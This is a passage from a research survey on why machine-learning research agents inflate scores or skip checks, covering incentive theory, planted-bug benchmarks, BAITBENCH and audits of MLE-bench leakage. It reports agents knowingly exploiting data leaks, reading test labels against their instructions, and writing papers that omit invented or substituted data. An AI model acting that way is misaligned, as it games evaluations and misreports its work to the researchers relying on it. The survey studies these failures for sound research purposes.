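where κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. If s is 2 points and u is 3, the best of sixteen candidates scores 6.4 points above the average candidate, but 4.4 of those points are luck. With four times as many validation examples, u falls to 1.5 points. The luck then shrinks to 1.6 points, and the real advantage grows from 2.0 to 2.8.

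To test the theory, Hu and Tang had small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep each rewrite that scored better. When the loop reused the same 16 questions for every decision, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one experiment that started from instructions that were already good, the reported gains on two tasks with 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

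Their remedy is to score the first and the current instructions on 64 unused questions, which takes about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. This removes the average bias and reduces the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. A loop rewarded for the reported gain would use that tenth of its budget and get, on average, a lower reward. Hu and Tang studied only instructions, not research code, so the size of the effect may differ for research agents.

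There is some evidence that luck matters less in machine-learning research. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expected performance to decline if their agent was overfitting the data that guided its search, but performance kept improving. Choosing the final solution on data the search had not used made little difference. They attribute the decline reported in earlier studies to noisy and inconsistent evaluation, not memorisation. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) also starts from the idea that something about ordinary machine-learning research keeps the gap between validation and true performance small, and tries to explain this by how far a solution can be compressed.

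Neither result is very reassuring about leaks, because a leak can fit into one short line of code. Larger validation sets don't help either, because they reduce the random variation in every score and so make it more certain that a leaky script with an 8-point advantage will win.

*LeakBench* (2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that selection alone can favour leaks. It tests systems that build models of patients' risk, both language-model agents and conventional programs, such as one that adds one input at a time if it raises the score. The study concludes that optimising the score reproducibly pushes systems towards leakage. This does not require intentions or learning to hide anything, because a program that only adds inputs does neither.

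### An economic model of unmeasured work

Economists have studied a similar problem with human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes argue that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a classroom case of data leakage, in which a South Carolina teacher gave her students answers to the statewide tests in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

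In the basic version, the worker receives

wage = αx + β,

where x is measured performance, α is the commission and β is a fixed payment. Consider a building contractor who can spend time on finishing punctually, which the customer can measure, or on attention to detail, which the customer can't. The proof that a commission backfires is short:

1. An hour costs the contractor the same effort on either task.
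2. With a positive commission, an hour spent on punctuality raises the wage and an hour spent on detail does not.
3. The contractor therefore spends no time on detail.
4. By assumption, a job without any attention to detail is worth nothing to the customer.

The best contract in this model has no commission. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are willing to do some work without extra pay, so a contractor on a fixed wage will divide their time as the customer asks.

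For a research agent, the score corresponds to punctuality and checking corresponds to attention to detail. Raising the score and checking the work draw on the same limited time. *MARS* (2026), another research agent, formally defines its task as maximising a validation score within a time budget. Like AIDE's, its definition has no term for whether that score is sound.

In the model, however, rewarding the measured task also encourages the unmeasured one when work on one makes the other easier. Debugging after a low score is an example, because it improves both the score and the validity of the result. This does not extend to looking for faults that inflate the score, since fixing them lowers it.

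The fixed wage is harder to apply to research agents. In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every run, so the equivalent of a fixed wage is not to train on the score at all. The model would then rely on its instructions and on habits from its other training. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to a second. This result is easier to apply, and it suggests a separate checker whose reward doesn't depend on the score.

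Also unlike the contractor, a trained model doesn't have to work out which action earns the most reward. Training changes how often it does things it already does sometimes. If a model never checks for duplicates during training, the reward can't have discouraged checking, so the failure to check must have another cause.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to adapt the theory to such models. They assume only that a model behaves as if it were dividing limited effort among activities to maximise a weighted sum. A number λ, between 0 and 1, is how far its behaviour follows the evaluation rather than aims it has already absorbed. An activity that the user values at w gets the weight (1 − λ)w if the evaluation doesn't measure it, and λr + (1 − λ)w if it does, where r is the activity's weight in the reward.

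Suppose the user values the score and checking equally, so both have w = 1, and r is also 1. If the return on each activity grows with the square root of effort, the best division of effort is proportional to the squares of the weights. The user would want half of the effort to go into checking. With λ = 0.5, the weights are 1 and 0.5, so checking gets 20% of the effort. With λ = 0.9, it gets 1%. Unlike the contractor on commission, the model always puts some effort into the unmeasured task.

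Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the user wants, is a structural result of finite evaluation and not a bug that developers can correct. Their argument does not support such a strong conclusion. The way they set up the weights almost directly implies too little effort on unmeasured work whenever λ is above zero. The practical effect depends on how large λ is for a particular model and activity, such as checking data. They propose estimating λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation, but leave experiments to future work.

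### Other reasons an agent may not check

The incentive account explains why score-based training and selection would not encourage checking. It does not show that such training or selection caused a particular agent's failure to check, which has at least four other plausible causes.

The agent may lack the skill to check. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), language-model agents search for good candidates using noisy laboratory measurements. Their final choice is judged by its true value, so it helps to measure a promising candidate again, yet the study finds that agents misallocate their measurements. Since the scoring did not discourage re-testing, a lack of skill is a natural explanation, but the agents could also have picked up the habit in earlier training.

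Agents may skip checks because they have too little time or context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the formula, this is a high c. If checks used no time or context, an agent held back only by its budget should start to check, but checking would still lower a reward based on the inflated score by pb. Giving an agent more time does little to separate the two explanations, because it can use that time to try more candidates. The self-scoring version of AIRA2 had 48 more hours and did not improve.

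Agents may also imitate code from competitions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that many winning Kaggle solutions are public and that language models may have seen them in training. Some careless habits do little harm in competitions because the organiser keeps the test answers. A model that copies those habits into open research would produce leaks even if it had never been trained on a score.

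Finally, the instructions may ask only for a high score, so an agent that follows them literally has not been asked to check its work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) can test this explanation because it runs seven recent agents on tasks with optional shortcuts, once with a prompt that asks only for the best score and once with an added rule that warns against leakage, duplicates and similar problems.

The explanations predict different results when experimenters change one thing at a time.

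| Explanation | Change | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based training | Train one copy of a model on inflated scores and another on clean data | The second copy checks more often |
| Lack of skill | Say that there is a fault and reward the agent for finding it | The agent still misses it |
| Limited budget | Provide extra time and context that the agent can use only for checks | Checking becomes common |
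| Imitated code | Test the model before any score-based training | The same faults already appear |
| Score-only instructions | Add a rule about validity | Fewer faults remain |

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses a related design for teams. It varies the share of a joint return that each agent receives and tests whether effort changes where economic theory predicts. For research agents, an experimenter could vary the audit rate or the penalty and see whether the agents start checking near the threshold of (b + c/p) / a. This would show whether a model responds to incentives described in its prompt, but not what its training rewarded.

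Another test would compare two bugs that are equally hard to find, one that raises the score and one that lowers it. If agents lack skill, they should miss both about equally often. If the score guides their checking, they should find the score-lowering bug more often. A model could also have learned this pattern from people, who tend to look for errors when a result disappoints them, so the experimenter would need to test the same model before and after score-based training. Outsiders can't do that with a commercial model unless its developer gives them both versions.

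## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

Outsiders can put a fault into an AI agent's working folder and watch what the agent does, even though they usually can't learn how the developer trained a commercial model. Because they know where the fault is, they can count how often an agent misses it, which nobody can do with ordinary research. The meaning of the count depends on whether they had told the agent that something was wrong and whether the fault raised or lowered the score.

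### How experimenters plant and grade bugs

*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), a large experiment by a team from Google and two universities, gave 14 models machine-learning projects to repair, with planted bugs that lowered the score. The agents knew the code was broken. The team had trained four of the models on similar tasks. The others were commercial or openly available models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5.

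The projects come from the 22 competitions in the smaller "Lite" version of MLE-bench. MLE-bench supplies only the data and the grading code, so Wu and colleagues first built a working project of several files for each competition. These projects were unremarkable, with an average rank at the 49th percentile of the human competitors. The experiment then goes as follows:

1. A language-model agent reads the working project and inserts bugs wherever they fit, from data loading to the code that writes the final predictions. Sometimes it adds a comment that makes the change look deliberate.
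2. A script runs the damaged project. It accepts the bugs only if the run crashes or the score gets worse by more than three standard deviations of the normal variation between runs. If nobody has measured that variation, the score must get worse by at least 10%.
3. Another agent undoes the changes in turn until the original score returns. It then adds each change on its own to the working project, which separates real bugs from changes that have no effect.
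4. To make easier versions, Wu and colleagues remove bugs until ten, five or one remain. For the hardest version they double the size of the project and insert between 23 and 60.
5. The agent under test receives the damaged project, the competition's description and the score that the working version achieves. It can run any command and edit any file within a limit of 40 to 80 turns.

The main measure is

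recovery = score after the repair / score of the working project,

turned upside down where a lower score is better. A project counts as fully repaired only if recovery is at least 0.99, the main program still runs the files that contained the bugs, and a language model confirms a genuine fix for every bug. The second condition stops an agent from writing a new program that avoids the broken files.

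A machine-learning practitioner reviewed 30 of the bugs and considered 27 plausible in real projects. In one of the more realistic bugs, a neural network should return to training mode at the start of every pass through the data, but the damaged code switches it only once, before the first pass. After the first validation, parts of the network stay frozen for the remaining 44 of 45 passes, and no error appears. Bugs that looked like honest mistakes were the hardest to repair for all ten models that Wu and colleagues examined bug by bug.

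### A repaired score can hide remaining bugs

Each cell below gives the average recovery, followed by the share of the 22 projects that the model fully repaired.

| Model | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | 23–60 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.8% / 95.5% | 88.4% / 31.8% | 92.2% / 13.6% | 77.8% / 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95.5% / 90.9% | 85.5% / 27.3% | 86.4% / 31.8% | 64.3% / 0% |
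| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.5% / 77.3% | 75.2% / 18.2% | 71.1% / 0% | 41.3% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.2% / 63.6% | 67.5% / 4.5% | 53.7% / 0% | 30.2% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.3% / 27.3% | 41.2% / 13.6% | 18.5% / 13.6% | 22.4% / 4.5% |

With ten bugs, Opus 5.5 recovered 92.2% of the score but fully repaired only 3 projects (13.6%). Sonnet 5.5 recovered 86.4% of the score and fully repaired 7 projects (31.8%). These counts are small and each model attempted each project only once, so the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

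Full repair is also a very strict standard. Opus 5.5 fixed 80.9% of the individual bugs in this tier. If it missed bugs independently of each other, it would fix all ten in

0.809^10 = 12%

of the projects, close to the 13.6% that Wu and colleagues measured. The low figure therefore describes an agent that misses about one bug in five, not one that can't debug.

Opus 5.5 brought the score back to at least 99% of the original in 14 of the 22 projects with ten bugs (64%), but 11 of those 14 still failed the test for full repair. This matters for research agents because checking only the score would have led to all 14 being accepted.

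Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to improvements elsewhere in the code. Strong models choose better methods as well as removing bugs, and Opus 5.5 ranked higher than the undamaged version on 10 of the 22 projects. In the earlier notation, S = q + b + e, a bug that lowers the score by three points makes b equal to −3. If the agent also raises the true quality q by three points, the score S returns to the expected value, and the remaining bug can't be detected from it.

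The same gap between restoring the score and fixing the bugs appeared in a separate set of 190 projects, where each damaged version had ten altered passages of code. Claude Opus 5 restored the original score in 69% of runs, but a language-model review confirmed that it had fixed the bugs in only 53%.

Knowing the expected score helped the agents a great deal. In a project about identifying authors, one of the models that Wu and colleagues had trained fixed several bugs and reached an error of 0.4289. The working version's error was 0.4156, so the agent concluded that bugs remained, and it went on to find them all. A researcher with an open question has no expected score, and so could not tell from a first result of 0.4289 that 0.4156 was possible.

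### When the validation score looks normal

Wu and colleagues distinguish bugs by whether the agent can see their effect. They call a bug visible if it lowers the validation score that the project prints, and silent if it leaves that score intact and only makes the final test predictions wrong. This meaning of "silent" is narrower than the one used so far, because most of their visible bugs also run to the end without any warning.

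One silent bug was an off-by-one error in the label numbering. The project's validation score stayed at 0.953, while its test score fell to 0.017. With such an error, a model can recognise the right class, but the code records the neighbouring one.

All ten models resolved silent bugs at substantially lower rates than visible ones. A related breakdown by stage shows roughly how large the problem is. Opus 5.5 resolved 76% of bugs in the code that formats and writes the final predictions, Sonnet 5.5 resolved 69%, and Sonnet 5 resolved only 19%. Across all bugs in the three smaller tiers, the rates calculated from the published figures are about 82% for both Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 43% for Sonnet 5. The newer models have closed most, but not all, of the gap.

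One attempt by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, shows how an agent can miss a fault by focusing on a visible score. The task was to detect insults in online comments, and the only bug added random noise to the final predictions. The project printed a validation score of 0.804, and the agent knew that the working version achieved 0.809. It mistook the 0.005 gap for a sign of the bug, adjusted how the program turned text into numbers, and stopped after 43 turns without ever opening the file that wrote the predictions.

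These results are weak evidence of how often agents would notice a fault in ordinary research. Wu and colleagues told the agents to debug, so the agents didn't have to do the hardest step, suspecting that something was wrong, on their own. The benchmark also required each injected bug to crash the run or lower the score, so it leaves out faults that only inflate the graded score, which an agent working for a score has no reason to look for.

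Wu and colleagues classed 94 of the 364 changes in the original damaged projects as decoys because they left the test score unchanged and altered at most the validation score. The filter also removed nearly all of these from the smaller tiers. A leak of validation data into training would count as a decoy if it inflated the validation score without changing the final predictions. The classification doesn't separate changes that raised the validation score from those that lowered it, so the number of such leaks is unknown.

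Wu and colleagues also found signs of leaks that nobody had planted. They excluded 16 of the 200 projects they had prepared for training models because automated audits flagged every repair attempt on those projects for suspected target leakage. The audits relied on abnormally high scores, so they could have missed leaks that raised scores by only a few points.

### A task with a known ceiling

Experimenters can recognise a score that is too high much more easily when they know the best score an honest method can reach. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) built a task where this limit was known for two systems that turn a research idea into a finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They did not ask either system to look for faults.

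Luo and colleagues used models that are old by the standards of 2026. They kept each system's default models, except in The AI Scientist v2, where they used OpenAI's o3-mini to write code because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had just been withdrawn. The results show what can happen in such a system, but not how often it happens with current models.

They invented the task so that it could not be in any model's training data. Each case is a sequence of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule decides whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". For example, a rule might accept a sequence only if it contains exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red. The cases are split evenly between the two classes, with 20,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

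Luo and colleagues then flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. In half of the runs they did this to the validation and test sets only, and in the other half to the training set as well. If a method finds the true answer with probability a, and a share η of the labels is wrong, its expected accuracy on those labels is

a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η.

A perfect method has a = 1 and scores 1 − η, which sets a ceiling of 80% or 70%, depending on the noise level. Random guessing has a = 0.5 and scores 50% at either level. No legitimate method can beat the ceiling except by chance, because nothing in a sequence shows whether its label has been flipped. Luo and colleagues did not tell the systems about the noise and presented the ceiling to them as the best result so far.

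The comparison has to allow for chance. On 10,000 test cases, the standard error of an accuracy of 80% is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.4 percentage points.

Each system completed 20 runs. The table shows the ones that tell most about the method.

| System | Ceiling | Reported test accuracy | What the number indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 80% | 80.30% | Less than one standard error above the ceiling |
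| The AI Scientist v2 | 80% | 100% in two runs | Impossible on the noisy labels |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 70% | 97.48% and 100% | Impossible on the noisy labels |
| Agent Laboratory | 70% | 71.00% | About two standard errors above on 10,000 cases, less than one on 1,000 |
| Agent Laboratory | 70% | 66.00% | Nothing unusual |
| Agent Laboratory | 80% | 50.20% in two runs | Chance |

Luo and colleagues report that neither system peeked at the test data. The four impossible scores arose because The AI Scientist v2, though given a script for loading the full data, used a smaller sample or generated its own data. It did the same in the run that scored 80.30%. That score alone would not be suspicious on 10,000 test cases, and would be even less so on a smaller sample.

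A smaller sample of the original data can't explain a score of 100%. When a fifth of the labels are wrong, even a perfect method would match all the labels in a sample of 50 cases with a probability of only 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. The systems must have either used labels without the noise, as they would if they generated their own data, or trained on the test labels. The score proves that something is wrong, but identifying the fault requires checking the code and logs.

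The run that scored 66% is more worrying. Agent Laboratory had generated its own data in that run too, but the score was below the ceiling and looked normal. In the run that scored 71%, it had used only part of the data provided. A check for scores above 70% would have flagged that run but missed the generated data in the 66% run.

Agent Laboratory did not disclose the change in either of the two papers it wrote about these runs. The AI Scientist v2 also sometimes failed to say in its papers that the data were invented or incomplete. Agent Laboratory had recorded the substitution in its logs, giving faster training or prototyping as the reason. It therefore knew about the change and failed to report it, although it did not log the substitution as a fault. Luo and colleagues suggest that the systems' internal feedback favours quick solutions with high scores and doesn't enforce the intended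 procedure.

Luo and colleagues had told the systems that the best result so far was 80% or 70%, so a result of 100% should have looked odd. A careful researcher who got a perfect result, 20 or 30 points above the best known one, would check the data first. But a system that aims to beat a reference can take the same gap as success.

Five of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored within half a point of 50%, or chance, which means that the methods had learned nothing useful. Luo and colleagues were looking for scores above the ceiling and do not discuss these runs. The low scores also deserved attention, because a paper that presented such a method as a contribution would be as misleading as one with an inflated score.

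In 17 of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs, the second decimal place of the test accuracy is a zero, as in 50.20% or 69.00%. On 10,000 cases, that would be very unlikely unless the system rounded its results. It may well have rounded them, but it may also have used smaller test sets in more runs than Luo and colleagues identified.

The ceiling is also a blunt tool for finding real leaks. Suppose an honest method would score 60% on labels with 20% noise, and the model has memorised 30% of the test rows together with their labels. Its score would be

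0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%,

which is 12 points too high and still 8 points below the ceiling. More than half of the test rows would have to leak before this method passed 80%. The ceiling alone therefore can't support the finding that neither system peeked. It also depends on how thoroughly Luo and colleagues inspected the code of runs with ordinary scores.

### Which candidate the selection rule picks

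Both systems produce several candidate experiments and use a language model to select which to develop or report. That model has access to the test results. To test whether it uses them in its selection, Luo and colleagues changed only those results.

Luo and colleagues took five candidates from the logs of each of 20 research projects and ranked them from best to worst. In the control condition, the candidates' test scores followed the same order as their training and validation scores. In the other condition, the test scores were swapped so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and vice versa. A selection rule that ignored the test results would choose the same candidates in both conditions. They ran the selection rule ten times on each project, for 200 choices per condition.

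| Rank by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, control | Agent Laboratory, swapped | The AI Scientist v2, control | The AI Scientist v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the lowest-ranked candidate 49% of the time when that candidate had the best test score, and never in the control condition. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but it still picked the candidate with the best validation score most often. The 200 choices are not fully independent, because they come from only 20 projects, but the shifts are too large for this to matter much.

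In ordinary research, a method with the worst training score and the best test score would suggest a mix-up or a leak. The selection step returns only a choice, so the model had no obvious way to report the mismatch, and the choice alone does not show that the model missed it.

The rule could be defended on the grounds that a test score on 10,000 cases is precise and may be a better guide to quality than the validation score when the two disagree. But the system then publishes the same test score as its final result, which inflates that result by an amount that depends on how much luck is in each score. Luo and colleagues did not measure this. On tables with 10,000 rows, Roth attributed only about 0.4 points to luck when he picked the best of ten configurations, so candidates without a leak would gain little from the rule on a test set of that size. A candidate with a leak would gain the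 leak's whole effect, so the rule would tend to choose it.

Agents sometimes make questionable choices for reasons unrelated to the score. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues asked the systems to pick four of 20 datasets of graded difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 took 47.1% of its picks from the easiest fifth when it could see the best known score for each dataset, but 18.0% when it could not. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of its selections, however the list was ordered. If those datasets happened to be easy, a reader might wrongly suspect that it had chosen them to get high scores.

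### Leaks that agents can use or leave alone

*BAITBENCH* tests seven recent agents and makes the shortcuts optional, which more closely resembles the situation of a research agent with a leak in its data. The fault raises the score that the agent sees, and in one of the two conditions the prompt doesn't mention validity.

Each of the three tasks has training data, a public test set that the agent tries to do well on, and a hidden test set without the fault. The first task works like data with several rows per patient or device. The number to predict is

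y = β·x + b + noise,

where x stands for the 50 input columns and β for the weights that connect them to the outcome. The offset b is the same for all rows from one device and has nothing to do with the inputs. An honest model can learn β. A model that averages the training answers for each device also learns b, which makes it much more accurate on the public test set, where the same devices appear. The hidden set contains only new devices, so the advantage disappears.

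In the second task, each public test row has near-copies in the training data with the same answer. The third task has no pattern to learn because its labels are coin flips, so an honest agent should report that it can't beat 50% accuracy.

Each model made 180 attempts. Two language models, which could see the hidden scores, judged whether the submitted solution relied on the fault. They judged that it did in 60.2% of cases when the instructions didn't mention validity, and in 54.0% when the instructions included a rule against leakage and similar problems. Across both conditions, the rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of Kimi's runs recorded no experiments, which partly explains its low rate.

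The 60.2% figure, from runs without the validity rule, somewhat overstates bad conduct. Using device averages is ordinary practice when the goal is to do well on a test set that contains the same devices. It is a leak only when the claim concerns new devices, and the agents in those runs had no instruction about that. The 54.0% figure is better evidence because agents had been given a rule identifying the problem, and most behaved much as before.

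These agents had mostly noticed the fault. Another language-model judge read the runs that both earlier judges had classed as reward hacking. For six of the seven models, it found signs of awareness, such as naming the shortcut or questioning the method, in at least 88% of these runs. For Kimi, it found no such signs in 47.1% of 34 runs. The experiment therefore mainly shows agents exploiting a fault they knew about.

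This experiment can't give a good count of missed faults, because agents that miss the same fault can receive opposite verdicts. An agent that overlooks the near-copies and fits a simple linear model gets a valid result, and the judges count it as honest. Another agent that overlooks them may try a method that memorises rows. The agent keeps this method because it scores higher on the public test set, and the judges see a solution that relies on the duplicates. Only the agent's notes can show that it didn't know why the score rose.

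The judges found reward hacking in only 16.3% of cases in the task without a pattern, compared with 82.5% for the overlapping devices and 72.5% for the near-copies. That low figure depends heavily on the definition of reward hacking. Agents in this task often read the test labels directly and used them to compare candidate models, although their instructions allowed them to use the labels only through the scoring program. The judges did not count this as reward hacking if the final solution stayed near chance on the hidden set.

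Together with the debugging results, this makes it unlikely that recent models' failures come from a general inability to notice faults. Agents that knew about bugs repaired most of them, and unwarned agents often named the leak in their data. However, the planted leaks were fairly conspicuous. One came with a column that identified the device, and each dataset had a single leak with a large effect. The result could be very different for a feature that only a specialist would recognise as a stand-in for the outcome.

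### Explanations that the agent's own data contradict

An agent can also report a correct number and explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied this with a simulated light detector buried in ice. Agents had to find out whether photon arrival times can distinguish muons from electrons. In 4 of 20 attempts with Claude Opus 4.6, and in 3 of 8 with two older Gemini models, the agent got a result that held up but defended it with an explanation its own data contradicted.

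In five of the Claude attempts, Eulig's instructions included a planted falsehood, that electrons should produce a larger share of early light than muons. All five agents measured this, found that the share was about twice as large for muons, and rejected the claim. One of them then chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and justified it by saying that the muon's path alone spreads the light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. It did not check this claim against its own table, which gave a total spread of only 6.73 nanoseconds at the shortest distance.

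The other three Claude cases came from attempts with no hints. These agents measured how much of an event's light arrived in the first 20–25% of its duration. At 10 metres, this was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so the agents concluded that light from electrons has a sharper front. But electron events contained about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones stretched the total duration, so most of the light fell into the first quarter. The order was reversed within the first nanosecond, when 37% of the light arrived in muon events and 17% in electron events. The difference in the agents' measure had vanished by 25 metres.

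The code computed what the agents had asked for, so this error did not come from a bug. The measure did separate the particles at 10 metres. A test at that distance would have confirmed the result without checking the explanation.

Eulig groups all seven cases together, but they differ in what the agent had seen. In four of them, including the one with the planted falsehood, the contradicting numbers were in the agent's own results. The other three agents, which had no hints, never calculated the share of light in the first nanosecond, a check they could have made. Eulig classified every attempt himself, after the fact and in a single simulation, and he claims only that such failures exist, not how common they are.

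## Audits of code, scores and papers that agents produced

An auditor has to read an agent's code, logs and papers to find faults that nobody planted. Most such audits cover a few chosen cases, so they can show that a fault occurs in ordinary work but not how often.

### Training and test data joined before preprocessing

In *SEMPIPES*, Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter (2026) report leaks they came across while building a system in which a language model writes individual data-preparation steps. To test the system, they needed complete pipelines, programs that turn raw tables into predictions. They had two agents write some of these, AIDE and the general coding agent mini-SWE-agent.

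Several of the agents' pipelines leaked, often in the same way. The script stacked the training and test tables and then rescaled the columns or filled in missing values on the combined table. A minimal Python version of the pattern looks like this:

```python
both = pd.concat([train, test])
both["age"] = both["age"].fillna(both["age"].mean())
train, test = both[:len(train)], both[len(train):]
```

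Suppose the known ages are 20 and 40 in the training table and 90 in the test table. The script fills every missing age with 50, the mean of all three, whereas the training data alone would give 30. The filled-in training values therefore depend partly on the test data. The script runs without an error, and each line does what it appears to do.

Ovcharenko and colleagues trace the practice of joining the training and test tables to Kaggle, where it is common. It does no harm there, because competitors already have the test inputs and want a good score only on that fixed test set. It becomes a leak when somebody claims that the score will hold for new data. The researchers suspect that language models learned the practice from Kaggle code, but they did not test this.

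To see whether other people's agents did the same, they looked for published agent code and found only one collection. It accompanies CatDB, another system that generates pipelines, and holds scripts by both CatDB and AIDE. They point to three leaking scripts from each system, and each set of three includes one on airline data and one on house sales. They describe their search as superficial and didn't count the scripts without a leak, so the six examples show that the fault occurs in both systems but not how often.

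These leaks probably changed the scores very little. Rescaling on the full data had no measurable effect in Roth's or Sharma's experiments, and filling missing values with medians had none in Sharma's. But the same practice inflates scores more if the combined table also contains the test labels, as it may when an agent works on an open research question with all the data in one folder. Replacing categories with their average outcomes then typically inflates AUC by two points or more.

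An automated check that only runs the code would miss all six. It would catch a different problem that Ovcharenko and colleagues had with AIDE, whose scripts initially failed to run in up to a quarter of cases.

The lack of published code hinders audits. According to Ovcharenko and colleagues, the developers of MLE-bench declined a request for the records of their agents' runs, and the team behind AIRA-dojo, another set of agents, had not answered a similar request by late January 2026.

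### The gap between validation and test scores

An auditor who doesn't have the code can still compare an agent's validation score with its score on hidden test data. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo and colleagues, 2025) measured how the gap between these scores affects agents' results on MLE-bench. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that, in one experiment, choosing the final solution by hidden test score instead of validation score raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

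Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores, and to search that uses the same validation data both to improve candidates and to choose the winner. They add that scaffolds sometimes misread a score or fail to find it in a program's output.

Unlike the six leaking scripts, the 9 to 13 points are an average over a benchmark. However, they measure the combined effect of several causes, and some of the gap would remain in a search without any fault. Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and each has a 30% chance of a medal because of random variation in its test score. Picking one by its validation score wins a medal 30% of the time. Picking the best test score wins whenever at least one of the ten is lucky. If their luck is independent, that happens in

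1 − 0.7^10 = 97%

of searches. Real candidates share the same test rows and much of their code, so the effect is far smaller, but it has the same direction. Choosing by test score therefore overstates what an agent could gain from better validation.

A more direct measure is the gap for a single solution. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* uses the expected loss on new data minus the loss on the validation data. With accuracy in place of loss, the gap is validation accuracy minus accuracy on new data. A standard result in statistics limits how much of it luck can explain. If an agent fixes k candidates in advance and scores them on n validation rows, the probability that any of them beats its true accuracy by more than t is at most

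k × exp(−2nt²).

For 100 candidates and 2,000 rows, this falls to 5% at t = 0.044. A gap of 9 points would then be very hard to explain by chance, so an auditor should look for a leak, a bug or a difference between the validation and test data.

An agent's search breaks one condition of this formula, because the agent designs each new candidate after seeing earlier scores. The real limit is therefore higher, but the formula still gives a rough idea of which gaps are worth investigating. Readers of the MLE-bench leaderboard can't apply it because the leaderboard lists medals but not validation scores.

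### Answers in the benchmark's own files

A comparison with the hidden test can't reveal a fault in the test itself. Chan and colleagues report on the MLE-bench project page that, in four of the benchmark's 75 competitions, the files given to the agent reveal the answers.

| Competition | What reveals the answers |
|---|---|
| Recognising gestures | Data files for the test set contain the labels (issue 77 on the project's page) |
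| Locating smartphones | Log files in the test set make a perfect score trivial |
| Outlining structures in kidney images | A file for each test image makes a nearly perfect score trivial |
| Predicting which requests for free pizza succeed | A column with the giver's username, if known, reveals the outcome |

An agent can exploit the leak in the pizza case without intending to. If it passes every column to a decision-tree model, it will probably get a nearly perfect score, because the model will learn to use the username column. To use the gesture labels, an agent has to open the data files and extract them, so its code is more likely to show what it did.

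Implausible scores should be unusually easy to spot in MLE-bench, because Kaggle's records show how well the best human competitors did. A perfect score where no human came close would be a clear warning. But MLE-bench uses the human results only to award medals, so an implausibly high score gets the same gold medal as an excellent one.

In a fifth competition, on recognising spoken words, the preparation script did not keep speakers in the test set separate from those in the training data. This may raise any agent's score, and reading the agent's code would not reveal why.

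The top entry (77.8%) and LoongFlow (62.7%) are the only two of the 20 leaderboard entries dated after 24 April 2025 with a mark in the "Known Leakage" column. Submitters disclose leakage themselves, so this count is a lower bound on how many entries used leaked answers. The column does not identify the affected competitions or show whether an agent recognised the leak.

The four competitions make up 5.3% of the benchmark, so these leaks can raise a score by at most 5.3 percentage points. If the top entry won four medals per run because of leaked answers, it would still score about 72% without them, well above the best unmarked entries at 61.3%. The same loss would drop LoongFlow to 57.3%, behind three entries that now rank below it. This calculation covers only known leaks.

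Chan and colleagues have postponed the repairs until a second version of the benchmark to avoid invalidating the existing leaderboard. Until then, they ask new submitters to include the faulty competitions in their overall scores.

### Solutions that an agent looked up or remembered

An agent can also get a high score from a solution that somebody else wrote. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates three problems that people often call leakage: test data entering training through the agent's code, access to a competition's winning solutions during the run, and winning solutions in the language model's pretraining data.

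These problems distort different claims. A model built from the pizza-giver's username will fail on new requests, where nobody knows the giver yet. A copied winning solution may still work well on new data. If it does, its score reflects the model's quality fairly but is misleading about the agent's ability to do research.

| What happened | Does the submitted model work on new data? | Where an auditor might see it |
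|---|---|---|
| Validation rows got into training | Less well than its validation score suggests | The agent's code |
| The agent used answers in the benchmark's files | Probably not | The agent's code and the data files |
| The agent found the winning solution online | Probably | The log of its searches |
| The language model learned the solution in its original training | Probably | Possibly nowhere |

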